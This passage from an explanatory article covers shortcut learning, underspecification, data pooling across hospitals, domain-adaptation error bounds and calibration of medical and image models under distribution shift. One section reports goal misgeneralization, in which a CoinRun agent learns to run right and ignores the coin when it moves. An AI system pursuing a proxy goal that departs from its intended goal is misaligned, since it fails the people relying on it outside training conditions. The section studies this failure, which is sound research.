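X-rays often carry a laterality marker, a small label showing the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. When the researchers replaced the marker in one uninfected patient's image with the marker from an infected patient's image, the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 49.8%. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The reverse swap lowered the infected patient's probability only from 99.995% to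 98.8%, so the marker was not the only feature the network used. Other evidence suggested that it also used the position of the shoulders and the edges of the image, and some suggested that it used the lungs themselves.

Worst-case confounding also defeats the common remedy of training a network to ignore where an image came from. If source and diagnosis coincide, the network can't ignore one without ignoring the other. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both infected and uninfected patients. Janizek adds that changing the data had a sizable effect on performance, while changing the network's design had little.

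These networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Not every COVID-19 dataset has the same flaws, either. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separated infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled. The same tests showed no such differences in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, though those datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

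More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond the pandemic's first datasets. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable X-ray models a year into the pandemic. It warns that shortcut learning also affects models for other diseases and that adding data doesn't necessarily help. Performance can differ even between datasets from one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 classifier's AUROC was 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, which extended almost a year later. That drop could have causes other than a shortcut.

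### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Shortcuts are harder to identify when sick and healthy patients come from the same hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH patients and another on Mount Sinai patients, then tested both on patients from all three systems.

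| Training data | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |

Each network did best on new patients from its own hospital system. The drops in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai were too large to be explained by chance, but the drops in Indiana could have been due to chance because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

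Calibration suffered much more. The calibration slope measures how actual risk changes with predicted risk. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model, below 1 if the predictions are too spread out, and above 1 if they are too close together. The slope was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai network assessed NIH patients and 10.4 when the NIH network assessed Mount Sinai patients. Shortcuts may explain little of this, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, and a difference that large would ruin calibration by itself. Some of that difference arose because Mount Sinai's labels included cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

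Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system instead of the disease. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Laterality markers helped, but covering them up wouldn't have stopped the network from identifying the hospital system. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

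Differences like these can also exist inside one hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department on every one of 6,254 portable X-rays in the test. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so knowing the department would improve a prediction slightly without any information about the lungs. A dataset can therefore come from one hospital and still contain several sources. (Combining hospitals can create stronger shortcuts of the same kind.)

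This part of the study showed that the images contained the information, but not that the single-hospital networks used it to diagnose pneumonia. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) provides more direct evidence about one such feature, the direction the X-ray beam passed through the patient. Training a pneumonia classifier to ignore this direction improved its predictions at outside hospitals, which suggests that the ordinary classifier had relied on it.

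### Models that differ only in their random seed

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the one a model learns can depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data.

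Sometimes a shortcut really does give the best results on the training source. One skin cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink may reflect information that isn't in the photograph, such as the patient's history, in which case the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. With underspecification, a model that ignored the shortcut would do just as well on the training source, but the training procedure has no way to select that model.

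If the data caused the same flaw in every model, models trained in the same way should fail in the same way. To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets random choices such as the initial weights. They compared the models on ordinary data held back from training, then on stress tests that changed the inputs in ways that might matter in use.

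Fifty ResNet-50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The networks differed much less under other changes, such as showing familiar objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

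Even for pixelation, the differences between seeds were small compared with the average drop of 56 points, so an unlucky seed explains little of that drop. But changing the seed produces only some of the models that would do equally well on ordinary photographs, and others could differ more.

The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of fine-tuning. They compared the calibration of two of these models on four types of camera from the training data and one new type. The two models were calibrated almost identically on each familiar type but very differently on the new one. A hospital with the new cameras could therefore have received either model, and it could not have found out which by testing calibration on the familiar cameras.

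Data that cover too small a range can leave a model underspecified even when its formula is exactly right. In a standard model of an epidemic, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how quickly the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two pairs therefore produce nearly identical early case counts, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 4.5% with the second. Counting early cases more precisely would give a more precise growth rate but leave the peak almost as uncertain as before. To predict the peak, forecasters need later data or separate evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

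### A coin that was always in the same place

Systems that take actions can also learn shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right.

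Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 video game levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training. The training data included many levels with different layouts, but the coin's position never varied, so the agent had no evidence to distinguish the two goals.

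Counting the coins an agent gets can hide this failure. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. Most of the coins the agent got were probably just in its path, and it kept moving right when it passed the others.

The method also trains a critic, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's predictions on 950 images from the game. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic thus predicted a high reward where there was none, much like a classifier that is confident in a wrong answer.

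When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went after the coin far more reliably, and more variation helped further. The other 98% of levels reward both rules equally, so even a few exceptions can favour the correct one. Similarly, if a small share of the training patients in the logistic regression above had only the shadow or only the mark, the best-fitting weights would be 4 and 0, given enough patients.

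The exceptions don't always need to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. In mazes, however, agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the top right corner also went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a larger area during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. These results give no reason to treat 2% as a general rule, especially for an AI system whose good behaviour might be limited to its training scenarios.

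### When a shortcut is a fair predictor

Some features that look like shortcuts remain useful wherever people use the model. If COVID-19 is more common in older people, a network that estimates a patient's age from an X-ray can use that estimate to improve its predictions. DeGrave gave this example to the Allen School and said that such a shortcut "is not wrong per se". This holds if the association persists among the patients the model will assess and the feature is present when someone needs the prediction.

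Chest tubes can predict a collapsed lung across hospitals, but they often don't help diagnose one. Doctors use them to treat the injury, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that exploits common medical practice may do well at other hospitals and still have little clinical use. A researcher counting past cases in an archive could reasonably rely on the tubes, but an emergency doctor couldn't, because a patient with an undiagnosed collapsed lung doesn't have a tube yet.

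External validation can miss a shortcut that the hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on outside images as well as familiar ones. Some of the 0.76 AUROC in Valencia may therefore have come from features other than signs of COVID-19 in the lungs.

Even a legitimate predictor can mislead a doctor who doesn't know that the model uses it. Suppose a patient's odds of disease are 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) before considering age, and the patient's age doubles those odds. The correct probability is then 33%. If the model has already included age and the doctor adjusts for it again, the odds double twice and the doctor's estimate rises to 50%, even though the model's 33% was calibrated.

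## When adding broader data helps and when it hurts

A second hospital's X-rays might include patients who have the shadow without the mark, and a few such patients would be enough to show which rule is right. But hospitals also differ in ways unrelated to shortcuts. Their patients may be older or sicker, and their doctors may define a disease differently. A model trained on both hospitals' records has to fit all these differences at once, and it can perform worse at the first hospital than a model trained only on that hospital's records.

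Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, and variance is the random error that comes from having a limited sample. Data from the place where people will use the model have little bias, but there may be so few cases that the variance is large. Pooling data from many places reduces the variance but adds bias if the other places differ.

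### How many local cases are enough

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its patients develop an infection after an operation. The true rate there is 15%, and the rate across a large pool of hospitals is 10%. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. With n local cases, and a pool so large that its own variance is negligible, the expected squared errors are:

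Local data: 0.15 × 0.85 / n = 0.1275 / n

Pooled data: (0.10 − 0.15)² = 0.0025

The two expected squared errors are equal when n = 0.1275 / 0.0025 = 51. On average, the pooled rate is the better estimate when there are fewer than 51 local cases, and the local rate is better when there are more. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

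| Local cases | Local data alone | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| 51 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The threshold depends heavily on how much the hospital's rate differs from the pooled rate. If the pooled rate were 14%, the hospital would need 1,275 cases of its own before local data alone did better.

Adding more hospitals with the same average rate does not reduce the bias, and it can increase misplaced confidence. With 100,000 pooled cases, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 9.8% to 10.2%. That is a good estimate for the average hospital, but anyone who applied it to this hospital would be almost certain of a rate that is a third too low.

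### Partial pooling

The hospital can also take a simple average of the local and pooled rates. With 51 local cases, the average has half the expected squared error of either rate alone. Averaging halves both the bias and the random error, so each contributes a quarter as much to the squared error.

Partial pooling extends this idea to any number of cases by giving the local rate more weight as its variance shrinks:

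estimate = w × local rate + (1 − w) × broad rate

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between sites, and v is the variance of the local rate. Suppose 6 of a hospital's 30 patients had an infection, the broad rate is 0.10 and τ is 0.05. The local rate is 0.20 and v is about 0.20 × 0.80 / 30 = 0.0053, so w is 0.32 and the estimate is about 0.13. With 60 infections in 300 patients, the local rate is the same but v is a tenth as large, so w rises to 0.82 and the estimate to about 0.18.

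Using the observed rate to calculate v is an approximation, and a rough one for 30 patients. Another method assumes that the sites' true rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. If this distribution has the same mean and standard deviation as before, the method amounts to adding 35 imaginary patients, 3.5 of them with infections. The formula for ten successes in ten trials added two imaginary trials in the same way. The estimates are then 9.5/65, or 0.146, for the site with 30 patients and 63.5/335, or 0.190, for the site with 300.

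Estimating τ also requires data from other sites, and two or three sites provide little information about it. The weighted formula's estimate for the 30 patients would be 0.107 with a τ of 0.02 and 0.165 with a τ of 0.10. Partial pooling also treats the hospital as an ordinary member of the group, so a specialist clinic with a true rate of 20% would get estimates that were too low until it had several hundred patients. Hospitals that retrain a sepsis model on their own patients face a similar but more complicated choice.

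### A limit on error in a new population

These calculations concern a single rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a related result for classifiers that choose between two answers. They call the population that supplied the training data the source and the population where people use the model the target. For any classifier h from a given class of models:

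target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong. The distance d measures how differently the class of models can behave in the two populations. Two classifiers from the class may disagree more often in one population than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference in disagreement rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target error rates of the best shared rule, the classifier in the class for which that sum is lowest.

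The proof compares h with the best shared rule, h*. Whenever h is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target population. That rate can exceed their rate of disagreement in the source population by at most ½d. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong about it, so their source disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

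Suppose the shadow rule and the mark rule are the only two classifiers in the class, and 30% of patients at the new hospital have one feature without the other. Both rules have a source error of zero. They never disagree at the training hospital but disagree on 30% of the new patients, so ½d is 0.30. The shadow rule is always right at both hospitals, so λ is zero. The bound therefore limits each rule's error at the new hospital to 30%. The mark rule's error there is exactly 30%, but the shadow rule makes no errors.

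Training on patients from the new hospital can make the training data more like the patients the model will be used on, but it can't reduce λ. If two hospitals define a disease differently, no single rule based on the X-ray will agree with both, however many X-rays they supply. The bound covers only the share of wrong answers, so it doesn't limit how confident the classifier is when it is wrong.

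### Why the bound is often loose

This bound can be loose, meaning far above the true error, because it has to allow for the worst pair of classifiers in the class. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on classifiers that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. When the source was book or DVD reviews and the target was clothing reviews, the estimated distance alone added well over 0.5 to the bound, putting it above the error rate of random guessing.

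Measuring λ requires labels from the target population, and anyone with enough of them could train on them directly. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible for reviews because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) sharpens the classical guarantee but notes that λ still generally can't be estimated without target labels. Measuring the distance requires only unlabelled inputs, but finding the worst pair among all the classifiers a neural network could represent is computationally impractical. Approximations tend to underestimate the distance, so a bound calculated from them is no longer guaranteed to hold.

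Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, calculated four later bounds of this type for networks that read handwritten digits or chest X-rays. They chose favourable conditions, in which the relation between inputs and answers stayed the same and the source data covered every kind of target input. All four bounds still exceeded 100%, and much of the excess came from the terms that allow for a limited sample. Some of the bounds became informative after they used part of the training data to decide in advance which networks were plausible.

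The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate. Existing domain adaptation theory is also insufficient for analysing models first trained on huge general datasets, according to *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026).

### How much weight to give outside data

When a developer has some labelled cases from the target population, a second bound can suggest how much weight to give them relative to outside data. In a simplified form, it favours ignoring outside data entirely once the number of local cases reaches

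complexity / distance²

where complexity measures how flexible the class of models is. For the review classifiers, Ben-David and colleagues used a complexity of 1,601 and a distance of 0.715, which gives about 3,130 local reviews. The infection example has the same form, with a variance of 0.1275 in place of complexity and a bias of 0.05 in place of distance. Past the threshold, even an infinite amount of outside data would do more harm than good, because the error it introduces never shrinks.

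The figure of 3,130 comes from a loose bound, so it is a poor guide to how many reviews a developer needs. The bound was better at predicting the direction of changes. In the review experiments, reviews of more distant products made worse training data, and the best weight for local reviews rose with their number. Choosing the weight that minimised the approximate bound gave a low error on test reviews in every comparison.

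### When a second hospital makes an X-ray model worse

These formulas assume that differences between sources add a fixed amount of error when the data are pooled. With neural networks, pooling can also change which features the model learns to use. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest). They treated each collection, of between 100,000 and 243,000 images, as one hospital. They trained networks to predict nine labels: seven diseases, the presence of any of them, and no finding.

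For each label, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second one. They tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups (those with and without the label at each hospital) and recorded each network's accuracy in its worst group rather than its average accuracy. They made 108 comparisons, each with three random seeds.

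Adding the second hospital reduced worst-group accuracy in 47 comparisons (43%), even though the added images came from one of the hospitals in the test and so made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers randomly removed images to keep the dataset the same size as the original hospital's, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of pooling came from having more examples.

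These percentages include every decrease, however small. The networks' worst-group accuracy was also low to begin with. The median was 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia.

### How different disease rates create a shortcut

Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the MIMIC images and 1.31% of the NIH images. Because an image from MIMIC is about five times as likely to show pneumonia, features that identify the hospital help predict the disease when the two collections are combined, though not within either collection alone.

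Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. A patient with this shadow has a 59% probability of pneumonia at MIMIC's pneumonia rate and a 21% probability at NIH's. A network trained only on MIMIC would apply the higher rate everywhere and diagnose pneumonia in NIH patients with the shadow. A network trained on both hospitals could recognise an NIH image, lower the probability to 21% and classify these patients as healthy. It would be right about more NIH patients overall, but it would miss every one who had pneumonia and only a faint shadow.

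The results fit this explanation. Compton and colleagues separated the two groups that a hospital shortcut would classify correctly (ill patients at the hospital with the higher disease rate and healthy patients at the other) from the two it would misclassify. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose in the first pair and fell in the second. Adding a hospital also tended to do more harm when its disease rate was low relative to the original hospital's.

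The networks could easily have identified which hospital an X-ray came from. A simple classifier given only the networks' internal features could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied no training images. An 8×8-pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray was enough to distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time. The changes in group accuracy are better evidence that the networks used this information.

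Differences in disease rates between hospitals don't always cause harm. The rates of enlarged hearts also varied widely, from 2.5% to 17.1%, but adding a hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for that label. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see than pneumonia, which would make the network less likely to base its predictions on which hospital an image came from.

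Whether pooling hurts also depends on the measure. In the invented example, 21% is the better-calibrated probability for NIH patients, even though it leads to missed cases. Zech and colleagues found that training on two hospitals improved average performance on a test set that combined them. Compton and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their 43% is only how often some group of patients was worse off. A pooled model could be well calibrated on average at both of its training hospitals but fail at a third where the same scanner features go with a different disease rate.

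### Why balancing does not always remove the shortcut

An obvious remedy is to make the disease rates equal, which Compton and colleagues did by removing healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. The table shows how often adding each hospital's data after this change lowered worst-group accuracy compared with training on the original hospital alone.

| Hospital added | Worse without balancing | Worse with balancing |
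|---|---|---|
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC | 33% | 11% |

Balancing the pooled data reduced the number of comparisons in which pooling did worse than a single hospital from 47 to 21, out of 108. It improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of those 47 comparisons, but beat the single hospital in only 33. In 26 of the 61 comparisons where pooling had already helped, balancing made the result worse.

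Balancing can do harm partly because it discards data. Raising NIH's pneumonia rate from 1.31% to 6.82% would require removing about four-fifths of the NIH images. When the researchers kept the dataset size fixed, balancing did harm in 16% of comparisons instead of 27%. Giving images different weights would equalise the rates without discarding any images, but the researchers did not test this.

A network can also learn the shortcut from balanced data. Suppose a disease adds one unit of brightness to an X-ray, hospital A's scanner adds another, and half the patients at each hospital are ill. Disease and hospital are unrelated in the data as a whole. But an image with one added unit of brightness shows either an ill patient at hospital B or a healthy patient at hospital A. For these images, any clue to the hospital is also a clue to the diagnosis, so a network can still reduce its training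 error by using it.

This problem arises when the image does not reliably show which hospital it came from. Compton and colleagues found some support for this in atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Balancing failed most often for this label, and the networks' features for it predicted the hospital least accurately, at 93% compared with about 99% for other labels.

### Choosing which hospitals to add

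If data from some hospitals improves a model and data from others makes it worse, a developer needs a way to tell them apart before training. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for one in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using records from 12 American intensive care units. Their models predicted which patients would die. Each hospital's data covered 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing.

Adding hospital 443's records to the training data raised the AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. At hospital 73, a model trained only on hospital 199's patients had an AUROC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own. Only 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, so its 1,500 training records would contain about 28 deaths. That may be too few to learn from, even though the number of patients seems adequate.

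Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict which hospitals would make good training data for each other. Shen and colleagues had more success with a classifier trained to tell two hospitals' patients apart, similar to the one Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate the distance between products. The more easily it separated the patients, the more performance tended to fall when a model trained at one hospital was used at the other. The correlation was only −0.30, so most of the variation had other causes.

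They then used this score to choose three hospitals to add to hospital 199:

| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture of all the others | 0.842 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The theory predicts this order, but the differences are small. At most of these hospitals 5% to 10% of patients died, so a test set of 400 would contain only 20 to 40 deaths. The results also came from logistic regression. With a recurrent neural network at hospital 443, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals helped slightly.

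Better overall performance didn't guarantee better results for every group of patients. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 58% to 83% at hospital 443, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues attribute the decline at hospital 199 to small samples, so neither result is strong evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

### Separate models for judges and scientific fields

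The case for specialised models is strongest when the right answer itself depends on the source, because then λ is large. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. French law gives judges wide discretion in these cases. Models trained on a single judge's rulings reached F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of up to 92.85%. A general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings scored 82.63%. Some judges may simply be more predictable than others, which would inflate the best single-judge scores. But the specialised models did not transfer well to other judges, which is consistent with each having learned a particular judge's habits.

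The amount of specialised data available also matters. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had written about the questions in the scientists' own recent preprints (papers posted before formal publication). The researchers then trained models to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They compared a general model trained on all four fields with a separate model for each field.

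| Field (share of preprints) | Novelty: general → field model | Feasibility: general → field model | Probability of being true: general → field model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (68%) | 63.1% → 68.6% | 56.7% → 62.1% | 64.2% → 67.2% |
| Medicine (20%) | 62.2% → 66.5% | 66.0% → 59.6% | 68.5% → 65.5% |
| Social science (9%) | 62.8% → 64.3% | 62.2% → 62.2% | 63.6% → 66.8% |
| Chemistry (3%) | 62.8% → 60.0% | 59.1% → 47.6% | 67.7% → 62.0% |

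The biology model did better than the general model on all three ratings, so the extra data from other fields did more harm than good in biology. The chemistry model did worse than the general model on all three. Bao and colleagues conclude that a specialised model is better when a field has enough data of its own, and a general one is better when it doesn't.

Medicine fits this conclusion less well. It had about twice as many preprints as social science, but its specialised model did worse on two of the three ratings, while the social science model did better on two and tied on the third. Bao and colleagues describe medicine as the field with less data, which conflicts with their own shares of preprints, though the ratings could be distributed differently across fields.

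The chemistry result may also overstate the harm from using a small dataset. Its model was right on only 56% of the pairs it had trained on, so it had barely learned the training data, let alone memorised it. The researchers used the same training settings for every model to keep the comparison fair, but in a separate search they found that the chemistry model worked best with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) one-sixth as large.

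## Whether broad pretraining keeps image models calibrated under shift

A model can also learn from outside data before it is trained on its task. In pretraining, developers train a network on a large, general collection of images, and in fine-tuning they continue training it on images for one task. Pretraining only supplies the starting weights, so a hospital that fine-tunes such a network doesn't have to mix its labels with another hospital's. The images the hospital uses for fine-tuning may still be few, come from one source and cover a small range.

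Image models that start from broad pretraining are usually better calibrated under distribution shift than those that start from random weights. The reason is less clear, because pretraining also makes models more accurate, larger image collections tend to be more varied, and developers changed several other parts of training over the same years.

### Early results

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes as a shift grows. They trained networks on photographs and tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion got stronger. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted photographs, gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) for weak distortions but a considerably higher one for strong distortions. Averaging the predictions of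 several networks held up better, and making a single network larger did not give the same benefit.

In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that starting from a pretrained model could significantly improve calibration. Mohta and Raffel (2021), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, found that this benefit shrinks when the pretraining data differ from the data for the task. Ovadia and colleagues studied a different gap, between the training images and the images a model is used on. Both gaps are present when a network is pretrained on holiday photographs, fine-tuned on one hospital's X-rays, and then used on another hospital's.

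### From one million pretraining images to 300 million

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested whether more pretraining data improves calibration, using a family of networks called BiT. The researchers pretrained the networks on collections of three sizes, then fine-tuned and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the ECE after temperature scaling.

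| Pretraining images | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

As the number of pretraining images grew more than 200-fold, accuracy improved, but the smaller network's ECE stayed the same and the larger network's rose and then fell. The networks also trained for different lengths of time on the three collections, so the researchers ran another experiment with a fixed number of training steps. The number of pretraining images again had no significant effect on calibration. Training for longer made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

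The test photographs in this experiment came from the same population as the fine-tuning photographs, but shifted images gave a different result. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models and tested them on types of image missing from the fine-tuning data. In one task, models trained to recognise seven categories in photographs, cartoons and sketches had to recognise them in art. Among versions of the same architecture, those with larger pretraining collections tended to make fewer mistakes and have a lower ECE. Pretraining data may therefore affect calibration on unfamiliar inputs even if it matters little on familiar ones.

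There were exceptions. Training one family of models on 300 million extra unlabelled images didn't always lower its ECE. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text, can classify pictures without fine-tuning by comparing them with the names of the categories. When used this way, larger versions were worse calibrated than smaller ones.

A model can also have a lower ECE because it is more accurate, without being more cautious. On a task with 65 kinds of everyday object, Naganuma and colleagues' best model was right 87.4% of the time on the unfamiliar type of image, compared with 62.7% for a standard ResNet-50. (The better model had more pretraining data, but it was also larger and had a different architecture.) If both models were 95% confident on average, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 32.3 percentage points for the ResNet-50 and 7.6 points for the better model.

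### Eight tasks with real shifts

Blurring a photograph is easy to do in a laboratory, but a hospital is more likely to buy a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested calibration on shifts that arise in practice. They trained 420 models on eight tasks:

| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | One model of scanner | Other models of scanner |
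| Signs of disease in chest X-rays | One hospital's collection | Another hospital's collection |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | United States | France and India |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| 182 labels for wildlife photographs | Some camera locations | Other camera locations |
| 17 categories of living thing | Some kinds in each category | Other kinds in the same categories |
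| 30 broader categories | Some kinds in each category | Other kinds in the same categories |
| 345 categories of object | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |

For each task, the researchers trained six architectures from random starting weights and fine-tuned four general foundation models. For the medical tasks, they also fine-tuned a fifth foundation model, which had been pretrained on biomedical images and text. The foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift, whichever method the researchers used to correct the probabilities. This was a demanding comparison because the models trained from scratch already used one of the best correction methods in the study.

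The larger size of many foundation models does not seem to explain the difference, since among the models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. The researchers also compared two versions of a vision transformer, ViT-B. One started from random weights and the other from DINOv2, a foundation model trained on images without labels. The DINOv2 version was better calibrated, and because both versions were the same size, the researchers attributed the improvement to pretraining.

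This control rules out model size as the explanation, but it covers only one pair of models. The comparison also can't isolate which part of pretraining helped, because DINOv2 was trained on many more images and many more kinds of images than the version trained from scratch, and by a different method.

### What accuracy adds to a Brier score

The advantage of the foundation models was clearest in the Brier score, but Roschewitz and colleagues note that this is partly because those models classify better. The three invented models below answer yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is yes half the time. Each model is equally confident in all its answers.

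| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| C | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B's Brier score is less than half of A's. Model C is overconfident and still scores far better than A. A formula that Ovadia and colleagues describe separates the components:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

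Uncertainty depends only on how common each outcome is, so it is 0.25 for every model. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. It is 0.04 for A and 0.16 for B and C, because the answer is yes in 90% of the cases where B or C predicts yes. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true frequency. (Ovadia and colleagues call this term reliability, although a higher value is worse.) It is zero for A and B and 0.0081 for C. C's advantage over A therefore comes from its accuracy, and its overconfidence reduces that advantage only slightly.

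*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* removed the effect of accuracy by fitting a straight line that predicts models' Brier scores from their error rates, then checking which models scored better or worse than predicted. It found much the same differences between families of models as it had with the ECE, so those differences were not just differences in accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues did not make this adjustment, but the foundation models had a lower ECE too, so their better Brier scores probably weren't due to accuracy alone.

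For many users, accuracy may matter more than a small difference in calibration. In the same 2021 study, the researchers assigned one penalty to each wrong answer and another to each case referred to a person because the model's confidence was low. They compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every combination of penalties they tried, as long as no more than 70% of cases were referred. But a difference of 0.009 is tiny. Su and colleagues' network had an ECE of 0.217 on unfamiliar kinds of animal and object, and a mismatch that large could easily change which cases a doctor decides to check.

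### Newer models that are too unsure

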